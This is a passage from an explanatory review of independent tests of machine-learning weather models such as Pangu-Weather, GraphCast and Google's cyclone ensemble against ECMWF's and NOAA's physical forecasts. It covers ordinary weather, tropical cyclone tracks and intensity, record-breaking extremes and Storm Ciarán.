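The ensemble version of NeuralGCM, trained on the CRPS, was an early success for this approach. In WeatherBench 2, its CRPS for upper-air fields was very similar to that of ECMWF's ensemble, and the RMSE of its mean was about the same. The spread among its members was about right at longer lead times but too small in the first days. Because the model includes a physical solver, its realism may not come from the training objective alone, so it is less direct evidence than the GraphCast experiment.

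The CRPS also has a weakness, because developers usually calculate it at each place separately, which doesn't test whether the forecasts for different places are possible together. In the storm example, a model could predict storms at both places half the time and no storm the other half. Its CRPS would match that of a model that always predicts exactly one storm, although neither of its two forecasts could come true. Rasp and colleagues recommend choosing scores to suit each use of a forecast, because no single score captures all aspects of its quality.

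## Independent tests on ordinary weather and tropical cyclones

Most of the comparisons so far came from the networks' developers. Huawei made Pangu-Weather's trained networks public, so other groups could run the model and choose the starting states, reference data and storms themselves. ECMWF carried out the most thorough of these tests. Its favourable findings about a rival are more credible because it had an interest in the reputation of HRES.

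### ECMWF's own run of Pangu-Weather

In 2023 Ben Bouallègue and colleagues installed Pangu-Weather on ECMWF's computers and started it from the same operational analysis as HRES. They used the 24-hour network to make ten-day forecasts. They did not retrain it on operational data, although they expected retraining to help. They compared six forecasts to separate the effects of the model, the grid and the starting state.

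| Forecast | Grid spacing | Starting state |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 9 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| Coarse IFS run | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather, second run | 28 km | ERA5 |
| 2016 version of the IFS | about 30 km | ERA5 |
| Ensemble mean | 18 km | Operational ensemble analyses |

Forecasts of Z500 and T850 were scored over the northern hemisphere on a 1.5 degree grid, against the operational analysis. Using that analysis favours HRES at short lead times, as scoring against ERA5 had favoured the networks in several of the developers' papers.

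In the winter of 2022/23, Pangu-Weather's RMSE after day 3 was as low as that of HRES for both Z500 and T850, and lower than that of the 2016 IFS. The ensemble mean had the lowest RMSE. At day 2, the ranking depended on the field and the season. In summer, Pangu-Weather was more accurate than HRES on T850 but less accurate on Z500, largely because of fast-growing errors over the central Arctic. In winter, its T850 errors were noticeably larger than those of HRES and similar to those of the coarse IFS run.

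Coarsening the IFS grid from 9 km to 28 km clearly worsened its T850 forecasts at day 2, but made little difference to Z500 or to either field at day 6. So Pangu-Weather's coarser grid was not much of a handicap on the scores where the model matched HRES.

For about the first four days, Pangu-Weather was generally more accurate when it started from the operational analysis than when it started from ERA5, although the forecasts were also scored against the operational analysis. Pangu-Weather could therefore match HRES without starting from ERA5.

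Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather's low RMSE came from smooth forecasts. They measured each forecast's activity, the standard deviation of its departures from normal weather. Pangu-Weather's activity was close to that of HRES throughout, while the ensemble mean's activity fell with lead time. Pangu-Weather's low RMSE therefore did not come from weakening the large weather patterns. Its maps did lack small-scale structure, but small features contribute little to activity.

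Its main weakness on ordinary weather was bias, or average error. The bias grew almost in a straight line with lead time, especially for Z500, and kept growing when the researchers extended the forecasts beyond ten days. The biases of the physical forecasts levelled off. Bias is one part of the RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE}^2=b^2+s^2$$

where $b$ is the average error and $s$ the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose that two forecasts both have an RMSE of 5, and that one has a bias of 3 and the other none. Subtracting the bias reduces the first forecast's RMSE to 4 and leaves the second at 5. Pangu-Weather matched HRES in spite of a larger bias, so a similar correction to both would have put it slightly ahead, as long as the bias stayed much the same from one season to the next.

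#### Station readings and shared failures

ERA5 and the operational analysis both come from the IFS, so station readings provide a more independent test. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared two-metre temperature forecasts with readings from European weather stations, after correcting for altitude differences between the stations and the models' terrain. The results were much the same. Pangu-Weather's RMSE was competitive with that of HRES, its bias grew with lead time in summer, and the ensemble mean was the most accurate from day 4. However, stations are unevenly spread, and one thermometer may not represent a grid cell 28 km wide.

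The two models also tended to make large errors on the same days. For Z500 over Europe in winter, the sizes of the daily errors in their six-day forecasts had a correlation of 0.54, though this doesn't show whether the errors occurred in the same places. Both models' forecasts for 6 February 2023 were very poor. The correlation suggests that some weather situations are hard to predict by either method, and that flaws in the analysis they start from affect both models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues concluded that learned models need ensembles just as physical models do.

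Chantry and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that the "headline scores" of the published networks held up to independent evaluation. They ran two of these networks, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, but their evidence was for Pangu-Weather. For FourCastNet, they showed only a forecast of one cyclone.

### Other analyses and Norwegian stations

Pangu-Weather was trained on data produced by the IFS, so it might have worked well only with ECMWF's analyses. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* by starting it from the analyses of three other systems: the American GFS and two Chinese models, YHGSM and GRAPES. They compared each run with the physical forecast from the same analysis. Pangu-Weather was clearly better than GFS and YHGSM, and better than GRAPES on some measures but worse on others.

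They also replaced the upper-air part of the GFS analysis over East Asia with ECMWF's, which improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts considerably for East Asia and slightly for the globe. A weather service that cannot afford a global physical model might therefore get better forecasts by improving the analysis of its own region. The study shows that Pangu-Weather can work with other analyses, but it covered only three starting dates, all in June 2023, which are too few to rank the models. It also used ERA5 as the truth, which favoured the network.

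In a much larger test, *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad, 2024) compared temperature and wind forecasts up to 60 hours ahead at 183 weather stations in Norway. Pangu-Weather was slightly better than HRES for temperature and slightly worse for wind speed. MEPS, a regional physical model with a 2.5 km grid, was clearly better than both. Local detail is especially valuable in Norway because of its mountains and fjords, and the global scores in the developers' papers could not measure how much a fine regional model adds.

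Pangu-Weather's advantage on temperature came mostly from a smaller bias. Bremnes and colleagues also trained a small neural network for each model on 2021 data to correct its systematic errors, then tested the corrected forecasts on 2022 data. The correction reduced the errors of the global models by up to about half and left Pangu-Weather and HRES about equally good for both temperature and wind. MEPS remained ahead for temperature until at least 42 hours.

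Pangu-Weather also benefited from starting from ERA5 at midnight, so its small lead on temperature is weak evidence that it was better. The study supports ECMWF's finding that the two models performed about equally well.

Bremnes and colleagues also found that corrected forecasts based on ECMWF's whole ensemble were significantly better than those based on its single control run in 91.5 percent of combinations of station and lead time. For temperature forecasts, having an ensemble mattered more than the choice between Pangu-Weather and HRES.

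### The cyclones of 2018 again

Bi and colleagues reported that Pangu-Weather's position errors for tropical cyclones in 2018 were 26 percent smaller than those of HRES at day 3 and 28 percent smaller at day 5. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same year. They started both models from the operational analysis and used ECMWF's tracking program to follow the storms in both. They compared errors only when the storm appeared in Pangu-Weather, HRES and the 2016 IFS.

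Pangu-Weather's cyclone positions were less accurate than those of HRES on the first day and more accurate after day 2, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. Part of the later advantage arose because storms tended to move too slowly in the IFS but not in Pangu-Weather. The results therefore supported a weaker claim about tracks, that Pangu-Weather was about as good as HRES rather than a quarter better. ECMWF also noted that its cyclone forecasts had improved substantially since 2018, so matching the HRES of that year did not guarantee matching the current version.

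Pangu-Weather forecast storms that were clearly too weak, with central pressure too high and winds too slow. The 2016 IFS did better on a similar grid, so the coarse grid cannot be the only reason.

Pangu-Weather also kept fewer storms through day 5. The table gives the number of separate storms at the start of the forecasts and at day 5, and the last row is calculated from the other two.

| Storms in 2018 | Observed | HRES (start / day 5) | Pangu-Weather (start / day 5) |
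|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 105 / 86 | 95 / 61 |
| Category 1 or stronger | 51 | 49 / 34 | 46 / 33 |
| Weaker | 56 | 56 / 52 | 49 / 28 |

The two models had almost the same number of strong storms at day 5, and nearly all of the difference was among weaker ones. ECMWF's comparison of track errors at day 5 covered 315 cases, whereas a test of HRES alone could have used 592. The average position error excludes storms that a model has lost, so Pangu-Weather's track score covers only the storms that remained in its forecasts.

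### Typhoons and hurricanes in 2023

Storms from 2023 came well after the period covered by the networks' training data. The meteorological observatory in Guangdong, China, began running Pangu-Weather in daily operations that May. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, examined the model's forecasts for 13 storms in the western Pacific. They started it from three analyses and compared the results with forecasts from the physical models of ECMWF and the US weather service. Each cell gives the average position error in kilometres, then the average error in maximum wind speed in metres per second.

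| Forecast | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 50 / 9.5 | 150 / 10.0 | 325 / 10.5 |
| Pangu-Weather from the IFS analysis | 50 / 14.4 | 136 / 16.5 | 299 / 17.5 |
| Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | 55 / 14.4 | 138 / 16.6 | 283 / 17.4 |
| GFS | 59 / 6.1 | 153 / 7.8 | 314 / 9.0 |
| Pangu-Weather from the GFS analysis | 73 / 14.0 | 160 / 16.2 | 362 / 16.9 |

Starting from the same analysis as the IFS, Pangu-Weather had a 13 percent larger mean position error at 12 hours. From 36 hours its mean error was 3 to 16 percent smaller, a statistically significant difference. The IFS had a lower median error up to 60 hours, so it had more very accurate forecasts, but a few large misses raised its mean.

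These results help explain why ECMWF found a much smaller track advantage for Pangu-Weather than Bi and colleagues did. Starting the model from ERA5 instead of the operational analysis changed its position error by only a few percent at days 3 and 5. If the same was true in 2018, the starting state can account for only a small part of the original 26 to 28 percent advantage. Differences in tracking method and storm selection are then the more likely explanation.

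The quality of the starting analysis still mattered. When Pangu-Weather started from the GFS analysis, its tracks were less accurate than when it started from ECMWF's, and less accurate than GFS's own tracks at every lead time. Shi and colleagues say that Pangu-Weather's tracks deviated less than those of the physical model started from the same analysis, but their averages support this only for ECMWF's analysis.

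Pangu-Weather's errors in cyclone wind speed were nearly the same whichever of the three analyses it started from, and were much larger than those of either physical model. When the real wind exceeded 51 m/s, the strength of a super typhoon, its forecasts reached only about 30 m/s. Winds in ERA5, its training data, reached only about 35 m/s, which accounts for much of the shortfall but not all of it.

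#### The hurricane centre's rules

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) applied the US National Hurricane Center's (NHC) standard procedure for judging forecasts to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and the later spherical version of FourCastNet. It covered more than 1,200 forecasts for storms in the northern hemisphere from May to November 2023, including the weak stages that some earlier studies had left out. All four networks started from the GFS analysis, and the same program tracked the storms in all their forecasts. On GFS forecasts, this program gave nearly the same errors as the official tracker, so the tracking method probably did not distort the comparison.

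GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the spherical FourCastNet had track errors comparable to ECMWF's, while the original FourCastNet was closer to GFS. GraphCast was the most accurate from day 4, with errors up to 13 percent smaller than ECMWF's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lam and colleagues had found a significant advantage for GraphCast over HRES for 2018 to 2021. DeMaria and colleagues suggest that the storm samples and the GFS starting states may explain the weaker result.

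Pangu-Weather did well here, but its tracks in the Guangdong study were poor when it started from the GFS analysis. The American sample deserves more weight because it is much larger and covers several ocean basins. Its results also probably understate the model's accuracy, because DeMaria and colleagues used only the six-hour version, which needs more passes than the combination of versions that Bi and colleagues recommend.

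The American count of storms also differed from ECMWF's. Pangu-Weather kept a detectable circulation in more than 98 percent of cases through day 7, and up to 84 hours all four networks kept one more often than ECMWF's model did. The American program looked for a rotating wind field near the expected position and counted only cases in which every model had the storm at the start. The number of storms a network loses therefore seems to depend heavily on what the tracker counts as a storm.

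The original FourCastNet made a more obvious error, predicting winds above 500 knots (more than 900 km/h) in three forecasts for two typhoons. DeMaria and colleagues removed these forecasts from the sample because any forecaster would have rejected them. None of the newer networks made this error.

NHC issues its forecasts three hours after the nominal starting time, before the latest global model runs are available, so forecasters take the previous run, usually six hours old, and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength. With this adjustment, GraphCast's track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were 15 percent smaller at day 4 and 28 percent smaller at day 5 than those of the best operational model, ECMWF's. When DeMaria and colleagues added all four networks to an average of physical models, similar to the average NHC uses, its five-day track error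 fell by 11 percent. NHC's own five-day track forecasts had improved by about 2 percent a year, so this reduction equaled more than five years of progress. A network can improve such an average without being the best model if its errors differ from those of the other models.

#### Why the storms were too weak

The intensity forecasts had no skill. Even after the adjustment to the storm's current strength, all four networks had larger errors than a simple statistical forecast based on past storms and the storm's recent behaviour. Without the adjustment, their wind errors levelled off at about 40 knots (74 km/h) after three days. The bias was almost as large as the mean absolute error, which means that nearly every forecast was too weak.

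DeMaria and colleagues considered two causes. The first was the weakness of cyclones in ERA5, but within 12 hours the networks' bias had become larger than that of ECMWF's physical model, and it kept growing. The second possible cause was training that rewards hedging about a storm's position. To test how much this could matter, they used an idealised storm whose wind speed at distance $r$ from the centre is

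$$V=V_m\frac{r}{r_m}\;\;(r\le r_m),\qquad V=V_m\sqrt{\frac{r_m}{r}}\;\;(r>r_m)$$

The storm began with a maximum wind $V_m$ of 53 knots at a radius $r_m$ of 40 km. They moved it by 15 km, about as much as the networks' track error grows in six hours. Then they found the values of $V_m$ and $r_m$ that minimized the squared difference between the displaced storm and the original. The best fit was a weaker, broader storm. They repeated the step 28 times, for a seven-day forecast, and the wind fell to about the level in the networks' forecasts. By day 5, $r_m$ had roughly doubled.

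The real networks weakened their storms faster on the first day, which DeMaria and colleagues attribute to ERA5 and hedging combined. The experiment shows that ordinary position errors are large enough to produce most of the weakening, even if the storm starts at the right strength, but an idealised storm cannot prove what happens inside a network.

#### Landfall

A forecast's average error over a storm's whole life may reveal little about how well it predicts where and when the storm makes landfall. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, collected 98 tropical cyclones that made landfall from 2020 to 2024. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, the spherical FourCastNet and ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS. The landfall results were mixed, and no model was consistently best across the two hemispheres.

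The networks mostly predicted pressure at landfall better than HRES in the western hemisphere, though less well at longer lead times. This is their most favourable intensity result in any of these tests, but every network was worse than HRES at predicting wind speed in the eastern hemisphere. GraphCast settled on the correct path of Hurricane Beryl early, while all the networks had trouble with the path of Typhoon Yagi.

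None of these cyclone tests included FengWu. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* ran FengWu alongside GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but started all three from ERA5, so its comparison does not test FengWu under real-time conditions.

### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF made AIFS operational in 2025 and added an ensemble version in July of that year. According to *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, AIFS combines a graph-based representation of the globe with a sliding-window transformer, so it draws on designs like those of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced AIGFS, a learned counterpart to GFS, in December 2025, along with an ensemble. Both agencies still run their physical models. The fact that they also run learned models every day is strong evidence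 that the good scores of 2022 and 2023 reflected practical value, but the performance of AIFS and AIGFS cannot show how good the earlier networks were.

In its first hurricane season, AIFS had the same strengths and weaknesses as those networks. Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, writes in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that its 2025 track forecasts were better than ECMWF's physical model, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a statistical correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer.

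#### The 2025 hurricane season

The most accurate learned model for hurricanes in 2025 came from Google DeepMind. It differs from GraphCast in its training data and in producing an ensemble instead of a single forecast. According to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google trained it on 45 years of tropical cyclone records as well as on global weather data, so it had information about the real strength of storms that ERA5 lacks.

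NHC used learned models in its real-time work for the first time that year. The *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compares the official forecasts with the models available to forecasters. In the Atlantic, the mean of Google's ensemble was the only model more accurate than the official track forecast, by a small margin and at lead times from 12 to 72 hours. ECMWF's physical model ranked in the middle up to 72 hours but was close to Google's in accuracy at four and five days. GFS was among the least accurate. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model did especially well from two to five days ahead, in a season when the official forecasts set several records for accuracy.

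According to the National Weather Service, NHC began using the new models as guidance during the season, so the official forecasts probably owe some of their accuracy to Google's. The comparison also excludes the first two Atlantic storms, because Google's forecasts were not yet available, and the Atlantic season produced only 240 official forecasts, compared with about 325 in a usual season.

Google's model ranked first for intensity in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to preliminary figures that WPLG Local 10 reported from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and one of DeMaria's co-authors. This supports the 2023 argument by Chantry and colleagues that the networks produced weak storms because of how developers had trained them, not because of a limit of machine learning. The intensity forecasts of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which were not trained in the same way, remain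 poor.

#### The 2026 hurricane season

Google's lead on tracks grew in 2026. According to Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September, which Lowry published, its track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were smaller than those of NHC and of every other publicly available model compared, and up to 30 percent smaller than NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and a weighted combination of several models was better than both. The figures did not include either of ECMWF's models. They also included no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first, Isaias, did not form until October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

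Forecasters need consistency as well as accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, Google's model had much smaller track errors than NHC, but at first its predicted path shifted far more from one forecast to the next than the official one did. NHC deliberately changes its forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because officials have to plan evacuations around them.

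Isaias struck Destin, Florida, as a category 2 hurricane in early October. The physical models at first predicted landfall farther west, towards Louisiana, while Google's model favoured the Florida Panhandle from the start. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) describes a comparison of ensembles by the company HurriLab, which used an energy score, an extension of the CRPS to positions on a map. Google's ensembles performed best, followed by the learned ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA. The physical ensembles of both agencies were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year average and a predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late.

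This was a single storm that the physical models forecast unusually badly, so it is a poor measure of the typical gap between learned and physical models. But it allows a direct comparison of each agency's learned ensemble with its physical one, which Franklin's figures for the season did not provide for ECMWF. Each agency's learned ensemble forecast the track better than its physical one, so the advantage in this case did not depend on Google's special training on cyclone records.

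## Independent tests on extreme and record-breaking weather

Good average scores don't show how well the networks forecast extreme weather, which does the most damage. Studies of extremes have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested different abilities. A network may forecast values that are rare in its training data but fail on values more extreme than any in that data. It may also forecast a storm's path and central pressure correctly but miss its fine structure, such as a narrow band of destructive wind.

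### Rare but familiar values

In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori compared HRES with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on near-surface temperature and wind. All three models started from the same initial conditions, taken from HRES, so the networks did not benefit from ERA5's later observations. They scored 702 forecasts from 2020 against ERA5 on a 1.5 degree grid, at lead times of 1 to 10 days. For each region, they pooled all grid points and dates and defined extremes as the hottest, coldest and windiest 5 percent, and then 1 percent. The table gives the global RMSE at day 3 and day 10.

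| Values scored | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest 5%, K | 1.50 / 2.65 | 1.32 / 2.48 | 1.40 / 2.97 |
| Hottest 1%, K | 1.67 / 3.35 | 1.59 / 3.13 | 1.62 / 3.75 |
| Coldest 5%, K | 1.19 / 3.07 | 1.12 / 2.98 | 1.06 / 3.00 |
| Coldest 1%, K | 0.91 / 2.51 | 1.03 / 2.65 | 1.03 / 2.66 |
| Windiest 5%, m/s | 1.89 / 5.63 | 1.74 / 5.67 | 1.87 / 5.71 |
| Windiest 1%, m/s | 2.24 / 7.27 | 2.09 / 7.34 | 2.25 / 7.40 |

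For the most extreme 5 percent of conditions, GraphCast was significantly more accurate than HRES at most lead times. Its advantage was smaller for rarer extremes. At day 3, its error was 12 percent smaller than HRES's for the hottest 5 percent, but 5 percent smaller for the hottest 1 percent. For the coldest 1 percent, HRES was the most accurate at every lead time. Pangu-Weather was about as accurate as HRES at short lead times, but less accurate for heat and wind at longer ones.

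The results also varied by region. GraphCast beat HRES in the tropics on heat, cold and wind at all lead times. But for the hottest 5 percent in North America, HRES had an error of 1.79 K at day 3, against 2.01 K for GraphCast and 2.32 K for Pangu-Weather. HRES was also better on heat in East Asia. Olivetti and Messori suggest that the networks lack relevant inputs such as soil moisture (dry ground makes a heatwave hotter), but they did not test this.

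Pooling values from a whole region limits what these scores mean. An ordinary afternoon in the Sahara can be among the hottest 5 percent of values on Earth, while a dangerous heatwave in Scandinavia may not be. Many of the coldest values probably come from Antarctica, where ERA5 is less reliable.

### Records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of values outside the range of the training data. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the networks had trained. Any value in the test year beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made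 up about one in 1,100 of the values tested, which makes them much rarer than the top 1 percent. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the heat records were not independent events.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when they kept only the largest record in each grid cell and month.

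HRES also beat the operational version of GraphCast, which Google had fine-tuned on HRES starting states from 2016 to 2021. That period includes 2020, which should have given this version an advantage. Olivetti and Messori took their GraphCast forecasts from the same archive, WeatherBench 2, so GraphCast's lead in their study may be overstated.

The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES underestimated heat and wind only mildly, and its error on cold records barely changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

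Linear growth alone doesn't prove that there is a cap. Let $y$ be the real departure from normal and $f$ the best average forecast from the information available, and suppose that this forecast explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in $y$. If both follow a normal distribution,

$$E[f\mid y]=R^2y,\qquad E[f-y\mid y]=-(1-R^2)\,y$$

With $R^2=0.8$, the forecast underestimates a real departure of 10 K by 2 K on average, and one of 15 K by 3 K. This calculation does not depend on what the network saw in training. The comparison with HRES is stronger evidence of a problem, because HRES fell short by less.

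### Scoring only the days when a record fell

Scoring forecasts only on record days creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that, given everything known when the forecast is made, a town has a 10 percent chance of a record 40 °C and a 90 percent chance of 30 °C. The table gives the RMSE of three ways to forecast the temperature.

| Forecast | Record days only | All days |
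|---|---|---|
| Always 31 °C, the average | 9.0 K | 3.0 K |
| Always 40 °C | 0 K | 9.5 K |
| 40 °C on a random 10% of days, otherwise 30 °C | 9.5 K | 4.2 K |

Scoring forecasts only on record days leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who predicts a record every day gets a perfect score. A forecast that accurately gives the average of the likely outcomes scores worse.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added checks that count false alarms. When both models caught the same share of records, HRES's record forecasts were correct more often than GraphCast's. They also compared HRES with the operational GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, though this test had far fewer cases.

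Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the problem further in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, using forecasts for 2022 and scoring all models against the HRES starting states. They included Aurora, a later Microsoft network. The table is calculated from their error rates, pooled over lead times of 1 to 10 days. For every 100 real records, it gives how many each model forecast correctly and how many false alarms it produced.

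| Model | Heat (caught / false) | Cold (caught / false) | Wind (caught / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 6 |

HRES correctly predicted the most records of every kind, but it forecast about 50 percent more heat records than occurred. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the record days, HRES generally came first. On a score that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all the networks at longer lead times. That score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. A forecast 2 K below the record threshold when the real value is 2 K above it gets a penalty of 4 points, while the reverse error gets 12. These weights would not suit a weather service that worries more about missed warnings than false ones.

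Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison with HRES always mixed two kinds of forecast, because HRES gives one possible outcome and a network trained on squared error gives an average. They found that HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80 percent of heat records, and they attribute its smaller errors on heat records to the fact that it is a single run.

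The third row of the toy example suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Even on record days, a single outcome drawn at random does slightly worse than the average, and is typically warmer than it only about half the time. To do better on those days, HRES must either be biased towards extremes or contain better information about them. Its many false alarms for record heat suggest a bias towards heat. For cold and wind, it forecast about as many records as occurred. On wind, it caught a larger share of records than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and a larger share of its record forecasts were correct, so false alarms cannot easily explain its advantage over those two networks. HRES may also have benefited from being scored against its own starting states.

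Another approach is to correct each model's forecasts before scoring them. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted every forecast into probabilities, using the relation between forecast and outcome that best fitted the test data. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not lead to a lower probability of high values. They then scored only the part of the distribution beyond a threshold. Because the conversion corrects for forecasting too many or too few extremes, the scores measure the information that remains. For 2020 forecasts, on a 1.5 degree grid with ERA5 as the truth, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including on records.

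The 2022 study used the same method on a 0.25 degree grid and found smaller differences. HRES no longer led consistently, and Pangu-Weather was generally the least informative. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from how often each model forecasts extremes, and users can partly correct for this. But the correction in these tests was fitted to the same data used to test it. Someone reading GraphCast's uncorrected map would still miss most of the records.

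### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

None of these comparisons shows what a network would have forecast if it had seen similar events in training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly by retraining FourCastNet five times on each of five training sets. The first set was the full data. The second left out every ERA5 state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly corresponds to a cyclone of category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. The third, for comparison, was the same size but left out random states without strong cyclones. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth lacked them only in the North Atlantic.

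The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, the study's threshold for category 5. Networks trained on the full data, or on data with random states removed, forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse. When their forecasts started one day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply after the first day, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When their forecasts started one day after the storm passed that level, they predicted that it would weaken.

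These networks had similar global RMSE and ACC to the others and forecast cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones about as well, so the standard scores did not reveal the failure. A forecaster using them would have seen a plausible category 3 storm when a category 5 was coming.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did better there, predicting strengthening in all the test storms, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as one trained on all the data. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean evidently improved FourCastNet's forecasts in another. Winter storms outside the tropics, which also reach pressures below 988 hPa, remained in the training data but did not help. These storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from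 condensing water vapour, and the two have different wind structures.

This is the clearest evidence that a network can fail to extrapolate, because the control networks had just as little data. It also qualifies the study of records by Zhang and colleagues, which defined records separately for each place. Temperatures that break a record in one place may be common elsewhere, so a network may have been trained on similar weather. The experiment covers only one type of extreme and one fairly old network, which Sun and colleagues chose because it took little compute to train.

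A common proposal is to build physical laws into the networks. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts obeyed the balance of forces that holds in a tropical cyclone above the layer of air affected by friction:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind around it, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the network's training data included strong cyclones. The violation therefore does not explain why only one group failed, and enforcing the balance might not fix the problem.

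### The winds of Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023 and cut off electricity to about 1.2 million households in France. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and its spherical successor from ECMWF's operational analysis of conditions two days before the storm's winds peaked.

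| | Lowest pressure | Peak wind at 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Physical forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s |
| Four networks | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

The networks forecast the storm's track well and its depth almost exactly, including a pressure drop of 34 hPa in 24 hours. They also placed it correctly relative to the jet stream that strengthened it. But none of them reproduced the narrow band of very strong wind southwest of the centre, or the sharp temperature contrast along the front beside it. Even in forecasts started a day before the peak, the strongest winds at 850 hPa were 4 to 8 m/s too weak.

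This error matters more than its size suggests, because a common rule assumes that storm losses grow with the cube of the amount by which gusts exceed a local threshold. If the threshold were 20 m/s, a wind of 34 m/s would exceed it by 14 m/s and a wind of 26 m/s by 6 m/s, and the cube of 14 is about 13 times the cube of 6.

The coarse grid of the training data does not fully explain the weak winds. ERA5 cannot resolve the finest structure of such a storm, but the networks' winds were weaker than those in ERA5 itself. Charlton-Perez and colleagues also examined forecasts from the physical system behind ERA5, which has the same 31 km grid, and those did not have the bias. The networks' training rewards smoothing, which is a plausible cause, though the study did not test this.

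ECMWF saw something similar in Storm Eunice in February 2022. Magnusson reports in *Exploring machine-learning forecasts of extreme weather* that Pangu-Weather indicated extreme winds four to five days ahead. It made the storm slightly too deep but somewhat underestimated the strongest winds over southern England and the Channel. The model also predicted exceptional heat about six days before the July 2022 heatwave, when the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C. Its maximum temperatures were lower than those of HRES, but ECMWF's last forecasts for Heathrow were also about 5 °C too low.

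### Newer probabilistic models

Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study of records, said in a statement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physical models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The study covered only networks that produce a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic networks to struggle similarly with records, because those networks learn from the same ERA5 data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing them.

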